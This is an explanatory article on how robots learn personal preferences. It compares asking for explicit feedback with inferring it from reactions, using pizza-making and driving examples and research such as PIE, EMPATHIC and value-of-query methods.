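# When a robot should ask for feedback and when it should infer it from a person's reactions

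## Explicit feedback, implicit reactions and the choice between them

Robots that help people in kitchens, hospitals and hotels have to adapt to personal habits that no programmer could know in advance. Researchers in human-robot interaction treat this as preference learning. The robot can already do the task, but it has to learn how a particular person likes it done, usually while that person is busy with their own part of it. It can ask the person for feedback, or it can infer their preferences from what they do anyway.

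In *Towards Better Robot Learners*, Candon (2025) illustrates this problem with an imagined robot that knows how to make a pepperoni pizza but does not know that its partner wants the pepperoni on before the cheese. The person has a "good job" button and a "bad job" button. When the robot hands over the cheese too early, the mistake is hardly worth a button press, so the person rolls their eyes and carries on. In an earlier version, from *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback*, Candon (2024) has the robot chop peppers too soon, and the person frowns, looks towards the "bad" button and decides against pressing it. Combining the two gives a good test case, in which the robot hands over the cheese too early and the person frowns and glances at the "bad job" button but does not press it.

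A robot that learns only from button presses has learned nothing from this. It could ask for feedback, but it could also ask for feedback after the sauce and the olives, and Candon (2023) points out in *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* that a robot that asked for feedback after every action would be annoying and distracting.

### What counts as explicit

Explicit feedback is a signal a person gives on purpose to tell the robot something, such as a button press, a correction, or an answer to a question. Implicit feedback is evidence of what the person wants that they did not intend as a message, such as a frown, a glance, or an ingredient put to one side. Much of it consists of reactions, which are whatever the person visibly does in response to a robot's action, including their next move in the task.

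Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, called communication explicit when the sender deliberately tries to share specific information, and implicit when the information is inherent in behaviour but not deliberately sent. They focused mostly on the robot's cues, but the definition applies equally well to a person's. Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, also distinguishes the two by intention, and adds that the meaning of explicit feedback is apparent while the meaning of implicit feedback has to be inferred.

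Those two tests usually give the same result, but a sarcastic "good job" is an exception. The speaker means it as a message to the robot, so it is explicit by intention, yet a robot that takes the words literally will learn the opposite of what the speaker meant. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon gives this as a reason she had so far left spoken language out of her work, because it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

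A person's task actions can also be either implicit or explicit feedback. If the robot hands someone cheese and they move it out of the way, they are probably just clearing space, but they still reveal that cheese was the wrong thing to hand over at that moment. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its learning method on this observation and treats every action the person takes in the task as implicit feedback. But the person could also shove the cheese aside pointedly while staring at the robot, which would be explicit feedback, even though a camera trained on the hand would record the same movement.

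Intention distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback better than how hard a signal is to read, because it tracks the extra effort the person made to give the feedback. Someone who is cooking has to stop to teach the robot by pressing a button, but can move the cheese as part of the cooking. Many deliberate signals are also hard to read, so difficulty doesn't separate the two kinds.

### From a signal to a belief

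To learn from either kind of feedback, the robot needs some way of writing down what a person might want. The usual device is a list of preference weights, numbers that say how much the person cares about each feature of how the task goes. Candon's pizza task has eight. Six concern the order of ingredients (cheese before sauce, say), and two concern how many ingredients may sit on the shared workspace at once. Multiply each feature of an action by its weight, add up the results, and you have a score for how well the action suits the person. The full reward for an action combines this score with a second one for getting the pizza made:

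reward = goal reward + γ × (weights · features)

Here γ sets how much preferences matter relative to finishing the job. The robot knows the recipe and which features might matter. It does not know the weights, so it has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the weights the person may have.

This set-up depends on Candon and colleagues' assumption that the same weights drive both what the person does and what the person wants from the robot. The assumption lets the robot treat the way someone handles the cheese as evidence about which ingredient to fetch next. Without it, watching someone assemble a pizza would teach the robot about assembling pizzas but not about which ingredients to fetch.

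The robot also needs a rule that connects wants to behaviour. People don't always pick their best option, so a rule that said they did would fail the first time somebody reached for the wrong tub. The common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, which says that people pick better options exponentially more often:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The probability of a choice is this expression divided by the sum of the same expression over every option the person had. The parameter β measures how consistent the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option. Economists and psychologists use the same formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also derives it. If all you know about someone is that their choices are, on average, within some margin of the best, this is the distribution that requires the fewest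 further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β.

As an invented example, suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, "pepperoni first" and "cheese first", and gives each a probability of 50%. It hands over the cheese, which the person can put on the pizza or set aside. The option that fits the person's preference has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β = 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, a pepperoni-first person sets the cheese aside with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. A cheese-first person does so 27% of the time.

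The person sets it aside. Bayes' rule says to multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of what happened if that hypothesis were true, then rescale so that the results add up to one. That gives 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365 for pepperoni first and 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135 for cheese first. After rescaling, the robot's belief in "pepperoni first" is 73%, and it rises to 88% if the same thing happens on the next pizza.

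The answer depends heavily on β. If the robot had assumed a very consistent person (β = 3), a single set-aside tub would have raised its confidence from 50% to 95%. With β = 0.1, its confidence would have risen to only about 52%.

Now suppose the person had also pressed "bad job". The robot again works out how likely each hypothesis made the press, multiplies and rescales. The formula is the same for explicit and implicit signals, which differ in the β the robot assigns to each and in the options it thinks the person had.

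Real systems can't list every hypothesis this way, because eight weights that can each take any value give infinitely many combinations. Jeon and colleagues note that the exact update is often intractable and that most methods approximate it. Candon and colleagues keep a set of candidate weight lists and adjust each one to make the observed choices more likely. They also assume that the person considers only the current step's reward, a simplification that Candon defends for actions as coarse as adding a topping. A robot that assumes this would misread a cook who does something awkward now to save trouble later.

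### Every signal as a choice

The example assumed a list of options (put the cheese on, or set it aside) without justifying it. Such a list is central to the theory of Jeon and colleagues. They claim that almost anything a person does around a robot can count as a reward-rational choice, meaning that the person chooses from a set of options in an approximately rational way to get what they want. For the robot to interpret a new kind of signal, its designer has to supply the set of options and a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because the robot can score its own behaviour but cannot directly score a sentence or a flick of a switch.

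| What the person does | Options the robot assumes they had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two robot motions | The two motions shown | Those motions |
| Demonstrates the task | Every motion they could have shown | Those motions |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on as planned |
| Rewards or punishes | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
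| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The human activity that would have led there |

The off switch shows why the theory is useful. Taken literally, pressing the switch only stops the robot. But if the robot treats the press as a choice between doing nothing and carrying on, it can infer that the person preferred a stationary robot to whatever it was about to do. The last row extends the idea furthest. If a robot can reach its goal over a paved path or a spotless carpet, the carpet's condition is evidence that people have been avoiding it, even though the robot never saw anyone walk past.

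The drawback is that the robot has to know what else the person could have done. When somebody compares two motions on a screen, the options are the two motions shown. Otherwise the robot has to guess the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences about the reward.

A robot can lose a correct inference by counting an unpressed button as approval. In the earlier example, the robot believes "pepperoni first" at 73% because the person set the cheese aside. Suppose it also treats the "bad job" button like an off switch, so that pressing it stands for "pepperoni now, please" and leaving it alone stands for accepting the cheese. With the same rewards and the same β, a pepperoni-first person would leave the button alone 27% of the time and a cheese-first person 73% of the time. When the person doesn't press it, the robot's belief in "pepperoni first" drops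 back to exactly 50%.

The basic formula has no term for the effort of pressing the button. If that effort is included as a penalty of 2, in the same units as the rewards, the belief falls only to 68%. If the person could not press the button because their hands were deep in dough, doing nothing was certain under both hypotheses, and the belief should stay at 73%. The method of Candon and colleagues in effect treats every missing press this way: it records a press when one comes and draws no conclusion when none does. This is safer than reading approval into silence, but it ignores the glance at the button, which is a reason to think that the person had considered pressing it.

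The frown is even harder to interpret, because people don't choose a facial expression by comparing the alternatives. A person sets the cheese aside for a purpose, so it makes sense to ask what else they could have done. Jeon and colleagues concede that their formalism won't cover every type of feedback, and involuntary expressions seem a likely exception. A robot can still learn from data how people tend to look when they are displeased, but it is then relying on observed patterns, which vary between people and cultures. Candon told AIhub that this variation made facial reactions hard to interpret, and that the first version of her framework used only task actions.

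### Three views of when to ask

A query is a question the robot asks a person to get explicit feedback, and researchers have proposed three policies for when to use one. The first is to ask rarely and learn what it can from the actions and reactions that the person produces anyway. The second is to ask when the robot is still uncertain and the value of the query, meaning how much the expected answer would improve its next choices, outweighs the burden of interrupting the person. The third, known as a deviation trigger, is to predict how the person will react to each of the robot's actions and ask when the actual reaction was improbable under that prediction.

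These policies can lead to different actions in the same situation. Suppose a robot brings a tub of cheese, the person frowns, and the robot's belief in "pepperoni first" is 68%. Under the first policy, the robot waits to see what the person does with the next ingredient. Under the second, it asks when the order of the remaining toppings depends on the answer, but not when the cheese was the last item to fetch. Under the third, it asks because of the frown. It would ask even if it were 95% confident that the person wanted cheese, since a person who wanted cheese should not be frowning at it.

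The best policy depends on how reliable reactions are, how much of a burden a question is, and when the situation is clear enough that the robot doesn't need to ask. Rarely asking is justified only if reactions are good evidence of what the person wants. The deviation trigger requires only that an odd reaction tends to mean something is wrong, but it fails if people frown at their own mistakes as often as at the robot's. If a question takes almost no time, attention or goodwill, a robot has little reason to interpret faces at all. Candon observes that at some moments it is obvious how things are going, and at others the person is too distracted to give a useful answer. A robot has to tell these moments apart, because it should keep quiet in both but can safely carry on only in the first.

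## The case for inferring preferences without asking

A robot that hands ingredients to a cook can learn from what the cook does with them. If it hands over a tub of cheese, the cook has to either put the cheese on the pizza or set it aside, and either choice gives the robot some evidence without interrupting anyone. A feedback button doesn't provide this evidence if the cook ignores it. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2020) makes a similar point about facial expressions. People already scowl at robot vacuums, so a machine that could read the scowl would learn from something they do anyway.

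Cui and colleagues expect reactions to be harder to interpret than deliberate feedback and to carry less information over the same period. But weak evidence adds up if there is enough of it. In the earlier pizza example, a third set-aside tub would raise the robot's belief in "pepperoni first" to 95%. A person might easily set three tubs aside in an evening, even if they would never bother to press "bad job" three times.

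People's reactions may also remain available for longer than button presses. Candon cites earlier findings that people may give a robot less explicit feedback as a collaboration goes on. Facial reactions fade somewhat too, but a person making a pizza has to keep adding toppings to finish it, so the robot can still infer preferences from those actions.

Some evidence suggests that inferring a person's goal from movement alone makes a robot a better partner. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an online study in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. One version of the robot kept to its original plan, and another replanned each time the person reached a target. A third worked out which target the person was heading for and replanned before they got there. The robot that replanned after each target finished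 faster than the one with the fixed plan, and the one that anticipated the person did better still.

A destination is easy to infer, though, because people tend to head straight for it. It is harder to tell from someone's behavior whether they minded what the robot just did.

### Learning what faces mean

Several earlier systems counted a smile as approval. Cui and colleagues instead tried to learn from data how facial expressions relate to rewards. Their framework, EMPATHIC, has two stages. In the first, people watch a machine do a task whose rewards the researchers know, and a neural network learns to predict those rewards from the viewers' faces. In the second, the machine uses the network's predictions to learn a task for which it is not given the rewards.

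The training task was a simple game called Robotaxi, in which a yellow bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid. The bus earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. To give the 17 participants a reason to care about the score, the researchers gave each of them $12 in poker chips, charged them $4 a session to lease the bus, and paid them $1 for every point it gained or fined them $1 for every point it lost. The bus was designed to drive badly. It repeatedly chose one of the three kinds of object at random to chase, and sometimes switched targets on the way.

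The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions for research. Participants who knew that a machine would learn from their faces might have started making expressions on purpose to teach it, which would have turned their reactions into explicit feedback.

Before training the network, the six authors checked whether the faces contained anything to learn. They watched the recordings with the objects disguised as coloured squares and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. They scored themselves with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. Their mean score was 0.209, not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.078). The best scored 0.569 and one scored below zero. So the recordings did hold usable information, but most of the authors could not reliably extract it.

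Two of the researchers also labelled the gestures by hand. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, typically about a second and a half later. Smiles made up a large share of all the gestures but had no strong connection with either kind of event, which is a problem for systems that treat them as approval. Reactions to roadblocks and parked cars looked much alike.

Face-tracking software measures facial muscle movement and head position in each video frame, and further processing picks out the rhythm of nods and head shakes. The network takes a short window of these measurements, starting at the event, and outputs a probability for each of the three rewards. Its input includes nothing about the game, so in principle the same network can be used on reactions to a different task.

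To turn these probabilities into a belief about the task, the bus considers all six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object. After each event it updates its belief in each assignment:

new belief ∝ old belief × probability the network gives to the reward this assignment predicts

In an invented example, the bus hits a red square. From the viewer's face, the network gives 60% to a reward of +6, 25% to −1 and 15% to −5. If all six assignments started out equally likely, the probability that red squares are passengers is now 60%. Next the bus hits a blue square, and the network gives 10% to +6, 40% to −1 and 50% to −5. That reaction looks like displeasure, so the probability that red squares are passengers rises to 71%. It is still unclear which of the other two colours is the parked car, but the bus has enough information to start chasing red squares.

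This method does not require a list of the other expressions the viewer could have made, a requirement that makes frowns hard to handle with choice-based models. However, someone must first collect facial expressions paired with known rewards.

Cui and colleagues ran three early tests. On unseen recordings of the same 17 people, the network ranked the objects better than chance (p = 0.0024, or p = 0.0207 when trained without the hand-labelled gestures).

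The second test was live, with ten new people. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran it in the homes of friends, who were not paid and had no practice game. The bus finished with a positive score in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven its most probable assignment was one that leads to the best driving. It settled firmly on assignments that put passengers first in only three sessions.

For the third test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort drinks cans from other objects. The researchers averaged the network's scores over each clip and over all the viewers, and the resulting ranking of the eight clips agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is encouraging for transfer between tasks, but averaging over viewers removes a lot of noise, and a robot in a kitchen can usually observe only one person's face.

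The viewers also had nothing to do except watch, which Cui and colleagues name as a limitation. People in ordinary settings are often attending to their own tasks, so the robot would have to determine whether a reaction was to the robot or to something else, such as when a cook frowns at a stuck lid.

A second weakness is that some kinds of mistake are hard to read from a face. The paper also describes networks trained to predict whether an action was the best available, or how far its value differed from the best one's. These networks did no better than always guessing the average. The paper suggests this may be because the face barely changes from one moment to the next while the correct label does. A tub of cheese that arrives too early is closer to these harder cases than to a crash, because the harm is that it disrupts the order of the toppings.

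A robot that relies on such a network can also get stuck on a wrong belief. In an offline check, the learner recovered the true assignment from four of six starting beliefs. The hardest to escape, which a single question would have corrected, was a 90% belief that had the passengers right but swapped the two penalties.

### Learning from the person's own work

Candon has since found that facial reactions help predict which of an agent's behaviours people prefer, but her method for learning during a collaboration doesn't use them. The method, PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback), learns from what the person does with the ingredients and from any button presses.

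At each step, PIE stores the person's action as accepted behaviour and everything else they could have done as rejected behaviour. If the robot hands over the cheese and the person gives it back, "return the cheese" goes into the accepted set and "add the cheese" into the rejected set. Button presses get the same treatment, except that they concern the robot's actions. A "good" press accepts what the robot did and rejects its alternatives, and a "bad" press does the reverse. All the stored pairs then enter a single likelihood, where w is the list of preference weights:

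L(w) = product over all stored pairs of [ sum of B(a) over accepted actions ÷ sum of B(a) over accepted and rejected actions ]

B(a) = exp( β × (goal reward of a + γ × w · features of a) )

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, applied to sets of actions. PIE uses the person's reward and a β for how consistently the person works to model their own actions, and the robot's reward and a separate β for how consistently they press to model button presses. Both use the same weights w, so PIE can multiply the likelihoods of the two kinds of evidence. The robot then searches for the weights that maximize L(w).

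Under the formula, a "bad" press is weak evidence. Suppose the robot could have fetched any of five ingredients, the right one has a reward of 1 and the others 0, and β = 1. The robot fetches the cheese, believing there is a 50% chance that cheese was right and a 50% chance that pepperoni was. A "good" press would raise its belief in cheese to 73%, but a "bad" press would raise its belief in pepperoni only to 59%, because the formula treats a "bad" press as a choice of any of the other four ingredients.

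If the person instead hands the cheese back, and their only alternative was to use it, the robot's belief that they want pepperoni rises to 73%. On these assumptions, an ordinary movement is better evidence than a deliberate complaint. The complaint becomes better evidence if people press buttons much more carefully than they cook. With β = 3 for presses, pressing "bad" raises the belief to 85%.

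Candon first tested PIE in 100 simulated interactions of ten pizzas each, with true preferences chosen at random for each interaction. She then tested it with 21 people, who each made three pizzas while a robot arm passed them ingredients. Error is the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. A conflict occurs when a robot using the estimated weights would choose differently from one using the true weights.

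| Evidence used | Final error, simulation | Final error, 21 people | Share of conflicting choices, 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 0.466 |
| Task actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 0.333 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 0.364 |

In simulation, the combination clearly performs best. The near-tie between buttons and actions is less informative than it looks, because each figure averages over three values of β (0.1, 1 and 10). The simulated person pressed the correct button after every robot action, but in a third of the runs the robot used β = 0.1 for those presses, which means it treated them as almost random. In those runs, learning from buttons alone ended with an error of 0.44, the worst result of all.

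Going by Candon's averages, the error in the remaining runs was about 0.16 for buttons alone and a little over 0.2 for actions alone. So if a person gave correct feedback at every step, and the robot gave it substantial weight, the robot would learn more from buttons than from actions. But people who are busy cooking don't give feedback that consistently, and a simulation that assumes they do can't show how much a robot would learn from an occasional button press.

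With real people, learning from actions alone did at least as well as learning from buttons alone, but the evidence is thin. The overall effect of feedback type on error missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Candon did not compare the conditions directly and asks readers to treat the findings with caution. Actions alone produced the fewest conflicts, but the gap between 0.333 and 0.364 is well within the margin of error.

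Even so, this is probably the best evidence for rarely asking. A robot that ignored every button press would have served these people about as well as one that used them all, though roughly a third of its choices would still have gone against their preferences.

However, the study does not compare inferring with asking. The robot occasionally reminded people that feedback was welcome but never asked them a question, and Candon notes that she did not study this kind of active learning. Unlike a volunteered press, which is about whatever the robot happened to do last, a question can be about whatever the robot most needs to know. PIE's results suggest that unprompted presses add little beyond what actions provide, but a well-chosen question could still add a lot.

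The participants also gave the robot more help than "inferring without asking" suggests. Each picked a preference from a list and talked through hypothetical cases with the experimenter, so they knew exactly what they wanted before they started. They then made a practice pizza with a simple preference, and Candon used it to fit the two β values to each person. The learning ran afterwards on the recorded data, so no participant worked with a robot that was adapting to them.

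Fitting β matters because, in a second set of simulations, the robot's final error rose when it misjudged how consistently the person chose their actions. The error rose most when the robot treated an erratic person as consistent, and so interpreted each slip as a preference. Misjudging the button presses mattered less, with an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.10 under the better assumption.

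PIE and EMPATHIC both learned to interpret people's reactions from sessions in which the researchers already knew the right answer. A robot in a stranger's kitchen has no such session to learn from, so it must either ask for one or rely on assumptions drawn from other people, which may not fit.

### Decoding perceived errors from brain signals

A robot may still be able to get feedback from someone who holds back both a frown and a button press. When people see a mistake, their brains involuntarily produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this response to train a robot arm.

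They started from a public dataset of 12 people whose brain signals researchers had recorded with a 32-channel system while the people watched a robot, which sometimes did the wrong thing. A small neural network learned to estimate, from two seconds of signal, the probability that the person had just seen an error. The reward is simply the complement of that probability:

brain-signal reward = 1 − P(error)

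The robot receives a reward of 0.1 when there is a 90% chance that the person saw an error, and 0.8 when the chance is 20%. Kim and colleagues combined this reward with ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

The simulated arm had to carry a can past four household objects. With only the ordinary rewards and penalties, its success rate was zero late in training. It succeeded in 39% of attempts when the brain signals were added, and in 54% with a detailed, hand-designed reward. The researchers describe the last two results as comparable, which is generous, although results varied so much that the gap is hard to interpret. The network was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people and barely better than chance for a few, but the arm could still learn from some of the weaker signals.

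The 12 people never saw this arm; Kim and colleagues replayed their old recordings into the simulation as though they were live. The experiment therefore shows that an error signal this noisy can train a robot, but not that a real observer's brain would produce an error signal when the arm passes too close to the cereal box.

A live version would require the person to wear an electrode cap, which most people would find more of an imposition than answering a question about cheese. The person would also have to be looking at the robot when it makes a mistake. The system would then need a way to identify the mistake, because the brain response indicates only that the person noticed an error, which might be their own, such as dropping an olive.

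### Acting to provoke an informative reaction

A robot that only watches has to wait for the person to do something revealing, which can take a long time if, for example, two cars have both stopped at a junction. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the robot acts to prompt a reaction. An autonomous car inches forward to find out whether the other driver is paying attention, because an attentive driver should slow down and a distracted one probably won't. Researchers call this probing. Unlike a query, it seeks implicit feedback, and the other driver need not know it is happening.

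To choose a probe, the car predicts how each type of driver would react to each thing it could do, and favours actions that should leave it less uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain:

reward for the car = H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × task reward

The number λ sets how much the car cares about its ordinary driving goals, such as avoiding a crash, while it investigates.

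Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the other driver being attentive or distracted. If the car stays put, both types of driver behave the same way, so the car gains no information. If it inches forward, an attentive driver might brake 90% of the time and a distracted one 20%. Braking then raises the probability that the driver is attentive to 82%, and not braking lowers it to 11%. On average, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.6. Whether that is worth the risk of inching forward depends on λ.

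Sadigh and colleagues tested this with a car that nudged towards another driver's lane, braked in front of a driver or edged into a junction. In simulation, probing gave the car more accurate beliefs than passive observation in every case. When the car only observed, it sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones. Probing also did better in a user study with a driving simulator, where the researchers distracted some drivers with mobile phones.

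The predictions need a good model of how people react. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general driver model from people driving in a simulator, then modeled a distracted driver by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. They also assumed that the driver can anticipate the car's next few moves and responds in their own best interest, and that the driver's state does not change during the encounter.

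With the pizza, the robot could likewise put the cheese and the pepperoni on the counter together and see which one the cook reaches for, rather than handing over the cheese and studying their face. It would learn nothing from bringing the mushrooms if everyone adds them last. But a cook who likes to have only one tub on the counter at a time would find two a nuisance.

Probing, unlike reading a face, demands something of the person. On the road, the car learns about the other driver by making that driver brake. Sadigh and colleagues say further work is needed to find out how willing people are to put up with such probes. That leaves a gap in the case for inferring preferences without asking, which rests on demanding nothing of the person.

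Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) later limited this risk in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*. Their method simulates many ways an encounter could go and lets the car take a probing action only if the average penalty across the worst fraction of outcomes stays below a threshold. In simulated merges and junctions, it succeeded more often and took less time than the alternatives they tested, but they have not tried it on people.

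Chakravarty and colleagues also design their probes to steer the other driver towards cooperating. This may make traffic smoother, but if a car pushes someone into giving way, it learns little about what they wanted. Similarly, a robot learns little about a cook's preferences if the cook uses the cheese because it is the only tub within reach.

Another problem with repeated probing is that people adapt to it. A driver who has learned that an autonomous car always inches forward and then stops may no longer brake. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that a probing car outperformed a passive learner in simulation, but it assumed a fixed human model and left for future work the problem of learning how the person adapts.

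Dragan points out that people change their behaviour when they know a robot is learning from them. A gymnastics coach demonstrating a move simplifies and exaggerates it rather than performing it as they would at the Olympics. In one of her examples, a person moves around a grid with two equally valuable spots. Someone acting for themselves goes to the nearer spot, while someone teaching the robot visits both to show it that both are valuable.

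A robot that expects ordinary behaviour can misread this kind of help. It might mistake the teacher's detour for a preference for long routes. If a cook pushed the cheese aside as a signal to the robot, PIE would treat it like any other tub the cook had set aside. PIE would also have no defence against a cook who set the cheese aside to mislead the robot. Cui and colleagues list this kind of manipulation among the risks of learning from reactions.

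## The case for asking when the robot is uncertain

A robot can only read a reaction to something it has already done. If the cook frowns when the robot brings the cheese, the cheese is already on the counter and somebody has to put it away. The robot can ask a question before it acts, and it can ask about something the cook would never think to mention. The cook can't see that the robot's next three trips depend on whether the pepperoni goes under the cheese, or that their feelings about olives don't matter tonight because there are none in the kitchen. The robot can work this out from its belief and its plan, so on this view it should decide when to ask based on its own uncertainty, regardless of how the person reacts.

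### What an answer is worth

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the person wants pepperoni next and a 30% chance that they want cheese. Fetching the right tub is worth 1 and fetching the wrong one is worth 0. If the robot acts now, it fetches the pepperoni, which has an expected value of 0.70.

Now suppose it asks first, and the answer it hears is right 90% of the time. It will hear "pepperoni" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, and its belief in pepperoni will rise to 95%. Otherwise it will hear "cheese", and its belief in cheese will rise to 79%. Either way its best move is to fetch whatever the person named, which will be right 90% of the time. The general rule is:

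value of a query = expected reward of the best choice after the answer − expected reward of the best choice now

Here that is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, so the robot should ask if the interruption costs less than 0.20 in the same units.

The value of asking depends on the stakes as well as on the robot's doubt. If the right topping were worth 10, the question would be worth 2. At the original stakes, it would be worth 0.60 if the answer also settled the order for the next two pizzas and the robot would otherwise learn nothing in the meantime. If the robot were already 95% sure of pepperoni, it would still order pepperoni after hearing "cheese", so the question would be worth nothing.

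Many systems instead score a question by its information gain, the same expected drop in entropy that guided the probing car. The question in the example yields about 0.46 bits whether the wrong topping ruins dinner or makes no difference. Information gain is easier to calculate because the robot doesn't have to work out what it would do with each answer. But a robot that maximizes it may ask questions whose answers can't affect what it does, such as a question about olives when there are none in the kitchen.

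### Asking only above a threshold

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, had robots calculate the value of a query while carrying out a task. One test case is a simulated car on a crowded motorway. Before it meets its passenger, the car trains on many sets of preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. For each set, it learns the Q-value of every action in every situation. An action's Q-value is the total reward the car can expect if it takes that action and then drives well by those preferences.

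On the road, the car doesn't know which set describes its passenger, so it keeps a belief over all of them. At each moment it goes through the following steps:

1. It lists pairs of actions it could ask about, such as "slow down" and "move right". A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so it samples some pairs at random.
2. For each pair, it uses the Boltzmann-rational model to predict how likely the passenger is to choose each option under each set of preferences.
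3. It works out what its belief would become after each of the two answers.
4. Under each new belief, it finds the action with the highest average Q-value. It weights the two results by how likely the answers are, then subtracts the average Q-value of the action it would take now.
5. If the best pair scores above a threshold, c, it asks that question. Otherwise it drives on.

In one example from the paper, the car is behind a slower vehicle and has no lane to its left. An aggressive driver would overtake on the right, and a cautious one would slow down. The car can't tell which kind of passenger it has, and the two actions lead to very different drives, so it asks.

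The fourth step must average over the belief first and then pick the action, as in the paper's verbal definition. The formula printed in the paper finds the best action for each set of preferences and then averages, which, taken literally, gives every query a value of exactly zero. In the pizza example, a robot that knew the cook's preference would always score 1, so the average is 1 both before and after the question.

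The method also makes two simplifying assumptions. Averaging Q-values amounts to assuming that the passenger's preferences will be known from the next step onwards, which is too optimistic. The method also ignores the car's chance to ask again later, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues expect these errors to partly offset each other, because the car would ask when knowing the preferences would help most. They leave a proper analysis to later work.

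The researchers compared this rule with one that asked at random moments and one that asked whenever the car was very uncertain how good its best action was, without checking whether an answer would help. They tuned all three to ask a similar number of questions in simulation, then had 22 people take five simulated drives with each rule.

| Average result | Value of the query | Uncertainty alone | Random moments |
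|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Questions repeated straight away | 0.00 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
| Gap between actual and preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |

The middle column shows a problem with asking whenever the robot is uncertain. Most of that car's questions repeated ones it had just asked, presumably because the answers did little to reduce the uncertainty that had triggered them. In a separate test, an agent searching a grid for a hidden goal did worse with the uncertainty rule than when it asked at random. The agent could be very unsure where the goal was when this hardly affected its expected score, and then fail to ask when it needed to.

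The two better rules differed less clearly in people's ratings. Participants agreed more that the value-based car asked at the important moments, but the difference in their ratings of its driving was not statistically significant. Every car in the user study asked for feedback, so the results bear on when to ask but can't show how much asking helped. Participants had also stated a preferred lane and speed beforehand, and the researchers had told them to be consistent.

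Myers and colleagues also tested the rule on a robot arm that had to push an object to a spot only the person knew. In simulation, the rule scored higher than the alternatives and asked fewer questions. They then transferred it to a physical arm, but a program still answered the questions. They report success only from starting positions where the method had already worked in simulation.

The threshold c should equal the interruption cost, which changes from moment to moment, but in these experiments c was fixed at 0.05 for the car and 0.03 for the arm. The suggested way to set it is to try values until the robot asks about as often as its designer wants. A person therefore still sets roughly how many questions the robot asks, and the method determines when it asks them. The method also assumes that answers arrive immediately, but someone deciding whether to overtake may not be able to answer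 that quickly.

### Choosing what kind of question to ask

A cook can say "yes" to a robot without looking up, but has to put the knife down to show it how to lay out the toppings. *INQUIRE*, presented by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues in 2022, lets a robot choose between four kinds of query. It can ask the person to demonstrate the task, correct a motion it proposes, pick the better of two motions, or say whether one motion is good or bad.

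To compare them, INQUIRE treats every answer as accepting some behaviours and rejecting others, much as PIE does with task actions and button presses. The robot finds the most informative query of each kind, then scores it:

score = information gain ÷ log(cost)

The researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a good-or-bad question. They offer these numbers only as an example, and the logarithm makes the ratios between them much smaller. A demonstration costs four times as much as a good-or-bad question, but it needs to be only 1.86 times as informative for the robot to choose it. A designer who believed that demonstrations really were four times the trouble would therefore get a robot that requested too many of them.

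Because INQUIRE divides expected information gain by the cost, and that gain is never negative, the score never falls below zero and some question always ranks highest. INQUIRE therefore always picks a question, without considering whether to ask one at all. A robot that subtracted the cost, as in the pizza example, could conclude that no question was worth asking.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the system on four simulated problems, including placing toppings evenly on the left half of a pizza, with 20 queries in each run. When the robot ignored how much effort each type of query required from the person, it usually requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In a problem where demonstrations were unavailable, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries before switching. When it took effort into account, it asked more good-or-bad questions.

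On average across the problems, INQUIRE learned better than robots limited to one kind of query, and better than a robot that always asked for three demonstrations and then for comparisons. The advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration is then likely to look much like the first.

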